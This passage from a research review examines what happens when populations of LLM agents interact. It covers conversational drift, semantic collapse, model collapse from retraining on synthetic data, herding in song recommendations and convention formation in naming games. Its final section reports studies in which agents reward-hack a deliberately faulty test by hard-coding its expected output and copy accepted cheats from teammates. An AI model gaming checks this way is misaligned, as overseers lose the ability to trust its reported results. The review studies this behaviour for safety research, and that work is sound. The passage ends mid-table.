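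Alexander and the interviewers also discuss "The Void", an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argues that developers trained models to play an AI assistant without ever fully defining that character, so a model fills the gap with patterns from its training text. This could explain where the lean comes from, but not why the conversation has phases.

A third possibility is that the copies have finished their discussion. Bowman says that when models discuss a subject, they reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the discussion, and only then move into bliss. If the software requires another reply, a farewell is the natural response to a farewell, and each one has less to refer to than the last. This fits the calming down, the early exits after seven turns, and the newer models' endless goodbyes. It doesn't explain why Opus 4's farewells turned to cosmic unity while Opus 4.6's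 shrank to a single emoji. Some tendency in the model still seems necessary to explain that difference, so the two explanations work better together than either does alone.

### Debates with a subject

Conversations can settle into a pattern even when they have a subject. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) held 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one participant supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

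The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. The result reflected how a model argued more than what it argued about. Debates between copies started in much the same place for every model, then diverged, with each model's debates moving toward a different region. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated some debates with different random draws, and when they gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant".

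The regions are broad, and one of the statistics used to show that they are separate is weaker evidence than it seems. It is the average squared distance between two models' final messages, divided by the spread of one model's own messages, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each set. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 whenever both sets have some spread, and it equals 2 when they have the same centre and spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

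The models also differed in style. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and Grok 4.1 was the most combative. Models picked up habits from their partners. They commented on the conversation more when debating Claude Haiku than when debating their own copies, and they became more flattering when paired with GPT-4o mini.

Pairing different models brought their final messages closer together by 23.6% on average, ranging from 68% for two OpenAI models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual end region, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Most models also moved far off the line between the two regions, so a mixed pair doesn't simply settle on an average of its members.

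Mixing models therefore may not reliably prevent drift. A model that resists its partner could keep a conversation from drifting, but it could also spread its own habits. Models can also come to share a style without sharing an opinion. In the debates, opinions did not become steadily more extreme. Several models moved towards neutral positions, some that had started as opponents became supporters, and Grok 4.1 kept its strong view.

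### A thousand rounds without a topic

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. Three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal. Each copy could see recent messages and search a long-term memory that held only earlier parts of the same interaction. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

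Kong and colleagues compared the meaning of the text in successive blocks of ten rounds, on a scale where 0 means that two blocks point in the same direction. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.192 from its first ten rounds. The copies kept using new words, so someone who counted words would have concluded that they were still exploring new ideas. The researchers call this combination of new words and little change in meaning semantic collapse.

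A group could stay near its starting point and still cover many different ideas, so the researchers also measured how many distinct meanings the text contained for its length. This score fell over time, but only by 0.020. The gap between this text and human discussion was larger. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.140 further from their starting points and scored 0.313 higher on variety of meanings. Some of that gap may exist because a Reddit thread usually involves more than three people, each with different experiences.

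Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds:

- **Changes to how the model produces text:** more or less randomness, longer replies, and a method that steers away from earlier wording.
- **Changes to what each copy reads:** no long-term memory, a memory search that favours variety, different prompts and personas, and random disturbances every 30 rounds.
- **Changes to the model:** versions with fewer safety restrictions, an internal adjustment that reduces agreeableness, and further training that rewards varied output.
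- **Changes to the group:** several different models together, between one and ten copies, and other software for running the conversation.

None of them reliably widened the range of meanings while keeping the text coherent. Raising the randomness from its minimum to an extreme setting multiplied one model's vocabulary by about 36, yet its conversations moved even less from their starting point than before (0.02 instead of 0.15). Text at that setting is often nearly incoherent, and one block of incoherent text probably looks much like another. Training for variety made separate runs differ, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense.

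Of the interventions that failed to prevent convergence, reducing agreeableness is the most informative. It cut the model's tendency to comply by 58%, but the conversations still converged, which is evidence against the idea that copies converge mainly because they are too polite to disagree.

Some interventions could still work despite these results. Most conditions had three runs per model, which is enough to detect a large improvement but could miss a modest one. The random disturbances were also a poor substitute for real news. None of the interventions gave the copies a task with results they could check or a steady supply of new facts, both of which agents with tools normally have.

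### One copy can do it alone

When Kong and colleagues let a single model read only its own output, it followed a similar course, moving away from its starting point at first, then slowing and levelling off. They conclude that this kind of settling may not require interaction between copies.

Given this finding, a long conversation between copies should be compared with a single copy that has read its own output for just as many turns, rather than with one that has answered a single question. Neither the bliss conversations nor the debates included that comparison, so they show where pairs of copies end up but not how much of the change required a second copy.

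Kong and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would work in either case. In a small model, Llama 3 8B, they found that some internal components became more active as the conversation went on. Many of these components match the current words to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever followed last time. In 759 such events, the earlier continuation became the model's most likely next token 61% of the time. Each repetition adds another example to the context for these components to match, and it makes little difference who wrote it.

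Other copies could still matter in two ways. The groups' growing vocabulary hid their repetition, which was easy to see in a single model because its vocabulary stayed small. A copy that gets stuck in a group also produces text that the other copies then build on, whereas a copy that gets stuck alone wastes only its own time.

### When agents have work to do

There is less evidence from working agents. The nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* shows that a conversation between agents can continue after it stops being useful when the task has no defined end. It shows much less about drift, because the researchers were trying to make the agents waste resources.

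A closer parallel to the bliss conversations occurred in Project Vend, an experiment Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. A Claude agent named Claudius sold snacks and other goods to office staff, and in the second phase another agent, Seymour Cash, was added as chief executive. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and ended up discussing "eternal transcendence".

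These agents drifted even though they had jobs, tools and customers. During the day, customers' messages kept bringing them back to business, but at night they may have had little to read except each other's messages. This explanation is a guess, because the account is an anecdote and doesn't compare nights with days. If it is right, agents are most likely to drift in quiet periods, and the simplest remedy is to let them stop when there is nothing to do.

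### When output becomes training data

The slower loop occurs when developers train each model partly on text from earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in their 2024 paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. The ninth generation, given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

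Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each generation learns from 1,000 documents written by the last. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from those documents, the fact is lost permanently, because later generations have no source for it. Common material is much less likely to disappear, so the text becomes more typical with each generation.

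Original data changes the outcome because it can restore the lost fact. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller. Responding to an earlier version of that work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that replacing all the old data at every step is unrealistic, since human writing stays on the internet when models add to it. They compared the results of replacing the old data and of adding to it.

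Their mathematical example is a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the error grows only by the factor

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original in the first case and about 1.55 times in the second. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes count for less. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained small language models and image models.

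Such a loop need not end in collapse if each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it, but the synthetic text can still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues showed for some simple models that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the result. Adding data each time also means that the tenth generation trains on ten times as much data as the first, which a developer may not be able to afford.

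The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse". *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions. Under some of them, a model collapses only if its error grows without limit, while under others any lasting loss of quality or variety is enough. Keeping the original data is good protection against unlimited error, but whether it prevents a lasting loss depends on how much synthetic text a developer uses and how that text is selected. Selection can help, for instance when a program runs generated code and discards what fails, because the test adds information that the model did not supply. It can also do harm, as in OpenAI's goblin case, where a reward favoured the habit that the loop was spreading.

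Kong and colleagues raise the further concern that synthetic training text taken from long conversations between models may have lost much of its variety before training begins. The standard calculations would then be too optimistic, because they assume that training starts with a faithful sample of the last model's range. The researchers did not train any models on their conversations, so nobody has yet measured how much the loss of variety during conversation adds to the loss from repeated retraining.

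## Do populations of copies turn early accidents into lasting outcomes?

An open-ended conversation has no expected outcome, so it is hard to tell whether it has gone astray. Groups that choose among fixed options are easier to judge, because researchers can run the same group several times, see whether it reaches the same outcome, and compare the result with the independent baseline. Two large studies from 2026 did this and seem to contradict each other. In one, agents recommended songs, and the outcome depended heavily on what the first few happened to choose. In the other, agents tried to match words, and large groups reached the same outcome every time.

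### The Music Lab

The song study repeats the Music Lab, a well-known experiment with people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

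The eight worlds are effectively eight repeats of the same experiment. In all of them, success was more unequal among songs than in the independent world, where participants chose on their own, and a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Success was even more unequal, and varied more between worlds, when the site ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

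People can also recover from a misleading start. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking in a music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, and the most appealing songs eventually regained their popularity.

### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran the experiment with 13 models, building each population from copies of one model. They generated 48 new songs, so the models could not have read about them in training, and used only the titles and lyrics, without audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. One at a time, the agents each picked four of the 48 titles, read those lyrics, and decided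 whether to recommend each song.

Each model had 17 worlds:

- **One independent world.** The 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order and no counts.
- **Eight weak-influence worlds.** The 720 agents in each also saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, but the order was still random.
- **Eight strong-influence worlds.** The 720 agents in each saw the counts, and the most recommended songs were at the top.

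The shared recommendation counts create a feedback loop. A recommendation raises a song's count, the higher count leads more agents to read the lyrics, and some of those agents recommend it too.

### Divergence and unpredictability

Both of the study's main measures use a song's market share, which is its fraction of all the recommendations in a world. Divergence compares the shares in an influenced world, p(i), with those in the independent world, q(i):

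D = Σ p(i) × ln[p(i) / q(i)]

The sum runs over all 48 songs, and D is zero when the two worlds match. (The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song, because a song with no independent recommendations would otherwise make D infinite.)

Unpredictability compares the influenced worlds with one another. It is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds j and k:

U = average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|

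The average covers all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

Suppose there are only three songs, with independent shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the shares in an influenced world are 20%, 30% and 50%, then D is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.5 × ln 2.5, or about 0.27. If all eight worlds end this way, U is zero, because they all differ from the independent shares in the same way. If some worlds end this way and others match the independent shares, U is above zero, and the result depends on each world's history.

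### How far the agents strayed

Seeing the counts changed the outcome for every model. Mean divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Divergence varied widely between models. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

The worlds also differed from one another. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, compared with 0.0028 for independent agents. At a U of 0.0239, making one world's result match another's would typically require moving 57% of the recommendations to different songs, compared with 7% for two groups of independent agents. The U values are small because each of the 48 songs has only about 2% of the market on average.

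Much of the difference between worlds appeared early. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well two measures predicted a song's share among later agents and in the world as a whole. One was the song's share among the first 30 agents in the same world, and the other was its share in the independent world. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match, for some of the populations under strong influence.

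| Population | First 30 agents and later agents | Independent world and influenced world |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.723 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5 | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.858 | 0.779 |
| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.982 | 0.177 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.118 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 under weak influence, but for people only under strong influence. A high number in the first column doesn't prove that an accident decided the outcome, because the first 30 agents have tastes and the popular songs may appeal to the model. For GPT-5, the two predictors are almost equally good. The evidence that accidents decided the outcome is much stronger for the Gemma models, whose later agents closely followed a ranking that had little to do with what their copies chose independently.

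The main pattern held after two changes to the design. Reducing the randomness of the output for the eight models without built-in reasoning slightly increased their average divergence, so random sampling isn't the main cause of it. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence under strong influence in every model, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75, but didn't stop the herding.

### Few signs of recovery

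A group that starts badly could still correct itself as more agents add their own judgments. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the independent ranking. In the original human data, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence.

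Some of the models' worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the changes averaged close to zero. GPT-5's population stayed close to its independent ranking throughout and had less to correct, so a lack of change doesn't always mean that a population was stuck far from that ranking. The results also don't rule out later recovery, since each world ended after 720 agents.

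### How far the human comparison holds

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data only as a rough benchmark because the human and agent experiments differed in several ways. People listened to the music, while agents read lyrics. People decided whether to download a song for themselves and could sample as many as they liked, while agents recommended songs and had to read exactly four. In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. The songs also differed. Only a new experiment that gives people and agents the same task could show how much of the gap is due to the models.

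The ninefold difference in divergence also needs care, because some of it may come from the models' narrower tastes. In the independent world, where there was no influence, the models' recommendations were more concentrated than people's downloads. Inequality there, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to nearly 1, averaged 0.446 for the models and 0.187 for people. Divergence (D) divides by a song's independent share, so a song's rise counts for more if it started with almost nothing. A song that goes from 2% to 20% adds 0.46 to D, while one that goes from 0.2% to 20% adds 0.92.

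Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, and the gap between models and people is smaller on that measure. Models without built-in reasoning were a little more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of the five were slightly less so under strong influence.

Another difference may have the opposite effect, making the models' extra susceptibility to the counts look smaller than it is. Even in the independent world, people strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, while most models chose almost evenly from all positions. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may therefore come from a reluctance to scroll.

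### A game of matching words

In the other study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason to agree. They used the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions form. The software picks two agents at random, and each says one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. The prompt never mentions a wider group, so nothing directly rewards agreement across it.

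An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers obtained the probability that the model would say each word, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents instead of calling the model every time. This made very large groups practical to simulate. Quadir, summarising the work for City St George's, University of London, says the groups ranged from two agents to a million. In tests on smaller groups, the simulations closely matched the results of running the models directly.

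The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". The researchers compared an agent's preference with an empty memory, before it had met anyone, with the word that groups of 24 settled on. Interaction changed the preference in three ways:

- **It amplified one.** A slight leaning in each agent became a much more reliable choice by the group.
- **It created one.** GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them settled on "African" more often.
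- **It reversed one.** Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but larger groups settled on "gay".

A group can reverse its agents' initial preference because an agent's first choice and its reaction to a mismatch are separate tendencies. Suppose that 60% of agents start with word A. When an agent that says A meets one that says B, the first switches half the time and the second only a tenth of the time, so on average mismatches move the group towards B. A test of single agents with empty memories would measure the 60% but not the switching. Flint and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the reversals they found, but they attribute collective preferences partly to how agents respond to accumulated memories.

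The outcome also varied by model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

### From chance to certainty

Larger groups were more predictable for every model and pair of words. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in essentially all. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White").

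Group size could also change which kind of distortion appeared. The Llama reversal from "straight" to "gay" occurred only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it. According to Quadir, senior author Andrea Baronchelli concludes that testing one group size isn't enough and that developers need to "sweep the range".

To explain the certainty, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an infinitely large group. This is a mean-field model, which means that it follows the share of agents in each memory state instead of following individual agents:

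dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k. The first term counts agents whose next meeting replaces that memory. The double sum counts agents that arrive in state k, multiplying the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j by P_k(i, j), the probability that the first agent then ends up in state k. The equation has no randomness, so groups that start with the same share of agents in each memory state always end with the same shares.

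A consensus is a state in which all agents remember only the same word. It is stable if a few dissenters tend to return to that word, and unstable if their number tends to grow. In some cases only one consensus is stable, so any large group that reaches a consensus will reach that one. For Llama with the words "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, and large groups keep using both words.

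Often a consensus on either word is stable, and the group's starting point determines which one it reaches. In the 2025 preprint of the same study, this was true of GPT-4o for all eleven pairs of words. Large groups of GPT-4o agents still reached one predictable outcome, because every agent started with an empty memory. By the same theory, a large group that began with a firm consensus on the other word would keep it.

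In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) studied how outcomes go from random to predictable as the population grows. The study used a simpler game, in which one agent names an object, another listens, and neither earns points. When eight GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winning name varied from run to run. With 800 agents, "Cat" always won.

Tanaka borrows an explanation from population genetics, where a gene can spread through a small population by luck even if it gives no advantage. An undecided agent still says one word, and the listener treats that word as evidence and becomes more likely to say it too, so an arbitrary choice can spread. In Tanaka's model, each agent speaks about once per round, and the number of rounds that luck alone needs to produce a consensus grows in proportion to the size of the group. A slight preference for one word pushes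 in the same direction throughout, so in a large group it has time to outweigh luck.

Longer messages also reduce the role of luck, because they reveal more of what the speaker would otherwise have said. Luck plays a larger role when agents react more strongly to each message.

### When the group starts with a majority

De Marzo and colleagues started groups from different splits of opinion instead of from empty memories. Their S-shaped curve for an agent's choice depends on its conformity, c, and its own leaning, h. They fitted it to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from gun control to pizza versus pasta. They then worked out when a majority can survive against the leaning of its own members. This requires c to be above 1 and the size of h to be below

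h* = s − artanh(s) / c, where s = √(1 − 1/c).

h* is about 0.14 when c is 1.5 and about 0.27 when c is 2, so stronger conformity can hold a group in place against a stronger leaning.

This condition held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the formula by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side that the model disfavoured. It correctly predicted which pairs would keep groups on that side and which would see them return to the other. The curve kept its shape across five wordings of the prompt, though a change in wording could move a particular pair across the boundary.

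The paper calls this outcome collective misalignment, meaning that a group holds a position it would not have reached from an even split. The term could also suggest a departure from human values, but the experiments don't necessarily show one. The model's own leaning may be no better than the opposite view, and the question of human values doesn't arise for pizza and pasta. Flint and colleagues explicitly limit their use of the term to the first meaning.

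In tests with 20 to 500 agents, conformity held steady or rose slightly with group size, while the agents' own leanings tended to weaken. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested earlier models and found that, for most of them, conformity weakened in larger groups. It also showed each agent the choices of all the others, but gave it no reason to prefer either option. Groups of more than about 30 Llama 3 70B agents or 80 GPT-4o agents were unlikely to reach full agreement in any reasonable time. A long list of opinions seems to have influenced those models less than a short one. Group size doesn't have this effect in the naming game, because each agent remembers five meetings however large the group is.

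### Do more capable models herd less?

In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general capability index strayed less from their independent choices. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance. But De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely.

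Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Agents choosing songs could read the lyrics and had a persona with its own tastes, so a capable model could weigh these against the counts. Agents in the opinion experiments saw only a list of other agents' positions and had to reply with one of two labels. Greater capability may mainly have helped them read that list more accurately.

Reasoning may matter as well. Hashemi and colleagues set reasoning to medium in models with an adjustable level, and the reasoning models diverged much less than the others. De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum in the models that offered it. No experiment has separated the effect of reasoning from that of having evidence to reason about. The song study also has only 13 models, and its reasoning models had much higher scores on average, so its trend could be due to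 reasoning or to general capability.

### Why one study found chance and the other certainty

Adding agents means different things in the two main experiments. In the song worlds, the added agents choose after all the others. The first agent sees recommendation counts of zero, but the second already sees the first one's recommendations. A handful of agents therefore choose with little or no influence from earlier agents, whether the world has 720 agents or 72,000.

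In the naming game, all agents start with an empty memory, so a larger group makes more first choices that no other agent has influenced. If each agent is equally likely to say either word, the share of first choices going to one word typically differs from half by 0.5/√N, where N is the number of agents. That is about 16 percentage points for 10 agents and half a point for 10,000. Early accidents therefore average out in large groups, and any preference the agents share then decides the outcome.

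Other features of the tasks push in the same direction.

| Feature | Song recommendations | Naming game | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the information | Counts include every recommendation since the start | Agents remember five meetings | An early accident stays visible in the counts but drops out of memory unless agents repeat it |
| Chances to choose | Each agent acts once | Agents choose again and again | Naming agents can abandon an early choice |
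| Options | 48 songs, some of similar appeal | Two words | A small lead can decide between songs of similar appeal |
| Result | Each song's share | Usually one winner | Song shares can vary even if the same song wins |

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) separately supports the third row. It describes groups of agents that had one incentive to drift towards a reward and another to stay on a target. The groups always concentrated in one place. When one incentive was clearly stronger, it determined the location. When the two were about equal, the location depended on the random draws in each run.

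On this account, small groups and groups whose members arrive one after another amplify accidents, while large groups that start together amplify whatever tendency the copies have in common. A group of the second kind has an unpredictability of zero, but its outcome may still be far from what its members would choose alone, as in the Llama reversal. Getting the same answer from several runs would not reveal the problem.

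Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. Hashemi and colleagues kept all their influenced worlds at 720 agents, and Flint and colleagues did not give their agents a permanent tally. One test would be to let the first several hundred agents in each song world choose before any agent sees a tally. If the explanation is right, the eight worlds should become much more alike. Another test would be to add a permanent tally to the naming game and see whether large groups become less predictable.

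Agents that share a message board or a code repository are probably closer to the song experiment. They often join at different times, and what the first ones write stays there until someone removes it.

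## Does rule-breaking spread from one copy to another?

The agents that recommended songs broke no rule by following the crowd, but agents at work usually have rules. One way to break them is reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick this up from their teammates. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About four fifths of them were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

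### One faulty test

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could stay honest by handing in correct code and accepting one failed test, or by explaining that the test was wrong. A cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer only for that test's input.

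Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file showing the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated (133 of 408), although the file was still empty and they had nobody to copy.

The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Many copies cheated at once because they had all read the same sentence, not because they had influenced one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harmless coincidence of the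 same kind. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop".

In the later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may tempt agents more than others. A team with a more tempting problem is more likely both to have a cheat in its record and to cheat again.

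In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% when the record contained no cheater to 96% when it contained one accepted cheater. For GPT-4.1 the two figures were 9% and 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra they were 17% and 58%. A teammate's cheat therefore has a large effect, though for Luna it is about half the size that the earlier figures of 94% and 4% suggest.

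### Copying a rejected cheat

Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it but didn't stop all of them. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

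Cheating also carried over to new work, but mainly within one context. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the context removed most of the effect.

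### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could influence a copy in two ways. The copy may take the label as a sign that the team tolerates cheating, or, if it is stuck, it may learn a working method from the code. Comparing results from several of Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna suggests how much the label and the code each contribute.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
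| No cheat and no mention of acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label or sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat labelled accepted, with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The second row is good evidence that permission leads agents to cheat, because those agents had no example to copy and worked out the cheat themselves. Agents that saw a cheat being accepted also often mentioned this in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a choice.

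Permission matters in other kinds of work too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Any model could see how to break the rule, so it did not need to learn a method from news about a peer. Yet when the fine was small, news that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect and lowered compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models.

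The third row of the table and the copying of rejected cheats are harder to explain by permission alone. But a teammate's code also shows what teammates do, so these results don't isolate the effect of seeing the method either. The cleanest test of that effect gave single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and telling agents that the snippet came from an accepted teammate made no further difference.

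Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Approval or an example alone is enough to make many copies cheat, and nearly all cheat when they have both. Correcting the label removes the approval, but copies can still follow the example if the code stays in view.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating can sustain itself from round to round, which a high rate of copying doesn't show. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 honest agents that submitted correct code. The other 191 made their own choices.

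On the first of two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% cheated three rounds later, so the share grew about 1.4-fold per round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

If all the new cheating came from copying, the loop gain would be about 1.4. But most of the 11% must have another source, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents making their own choices. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test, compared with none of 155 agents in teams of the same size with an empty record. Seeing the planted honest agents fail therefore probably led some agents to start cheating without copying anyone.

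This matters for judging whether the loop was running away. Suppose such failures push about 11% of agents into cheating in every round. A loop gain of only 0.75 would then produce nearly the same rise (11%, 19%, 25%, 30%), and cheating would level off at about 44%. With a gain of 1.4 and no further push after the first round, the figures would be 11%, 15%, 21% and 30%, and cheating would keep growing until few honest agents were left. Both cases go from about 11% to about 30%, so the first and last rounds alone can't distinguish them.

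On the second problem, all 3,055 other agents followed the rule, again counting each agent once per round, even though a planted agent was cheating in every network. So a cheat can spread on one task but not on another, even with the same model and the same kind of network. If the 2% rate among agents without a cheating neighbour includes this problem, the contrast with 44% looks sharper than it was on the first problem alone.

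### What honest agents can do

In half of the comparison on the first problem, the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12%, compared with 30% in the other half.

Warnings reduced cheating in smaller teams. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18, while a message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 when two did.

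The effect of a warning or objection depended on its timing and placement. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the software had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat was unlabelled. An honest agent's objection had little effect when it appeared as a note in the record instead of a chat message, as 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 when there was no note.

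Some models don't need a warning to keep them from copying the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In a population of its copies, the reproduction number of this cheat would be close to zero. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so the result doesn't show whether the company's other models resist the cheat too.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments can measure copying but not how often a cheat appears in ordinary work. In the teams where a third of agents cheated unprompted, the agents had been told how acceptance worked, and every task had a test that they could not pass without cheating. Real projects contain faulty tests too, but presumably not in every task.

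### When a peer only talks

Another preregistered study, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), found much weaker effects. It divided 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three copies of the same model, and added a fourth member to each team that the researchers controlled. Every agent had a different impossible programming task, so it could not copy a teammate's code. After all three copies had run their tests once, the fourth member either said that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or said nothing.

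| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
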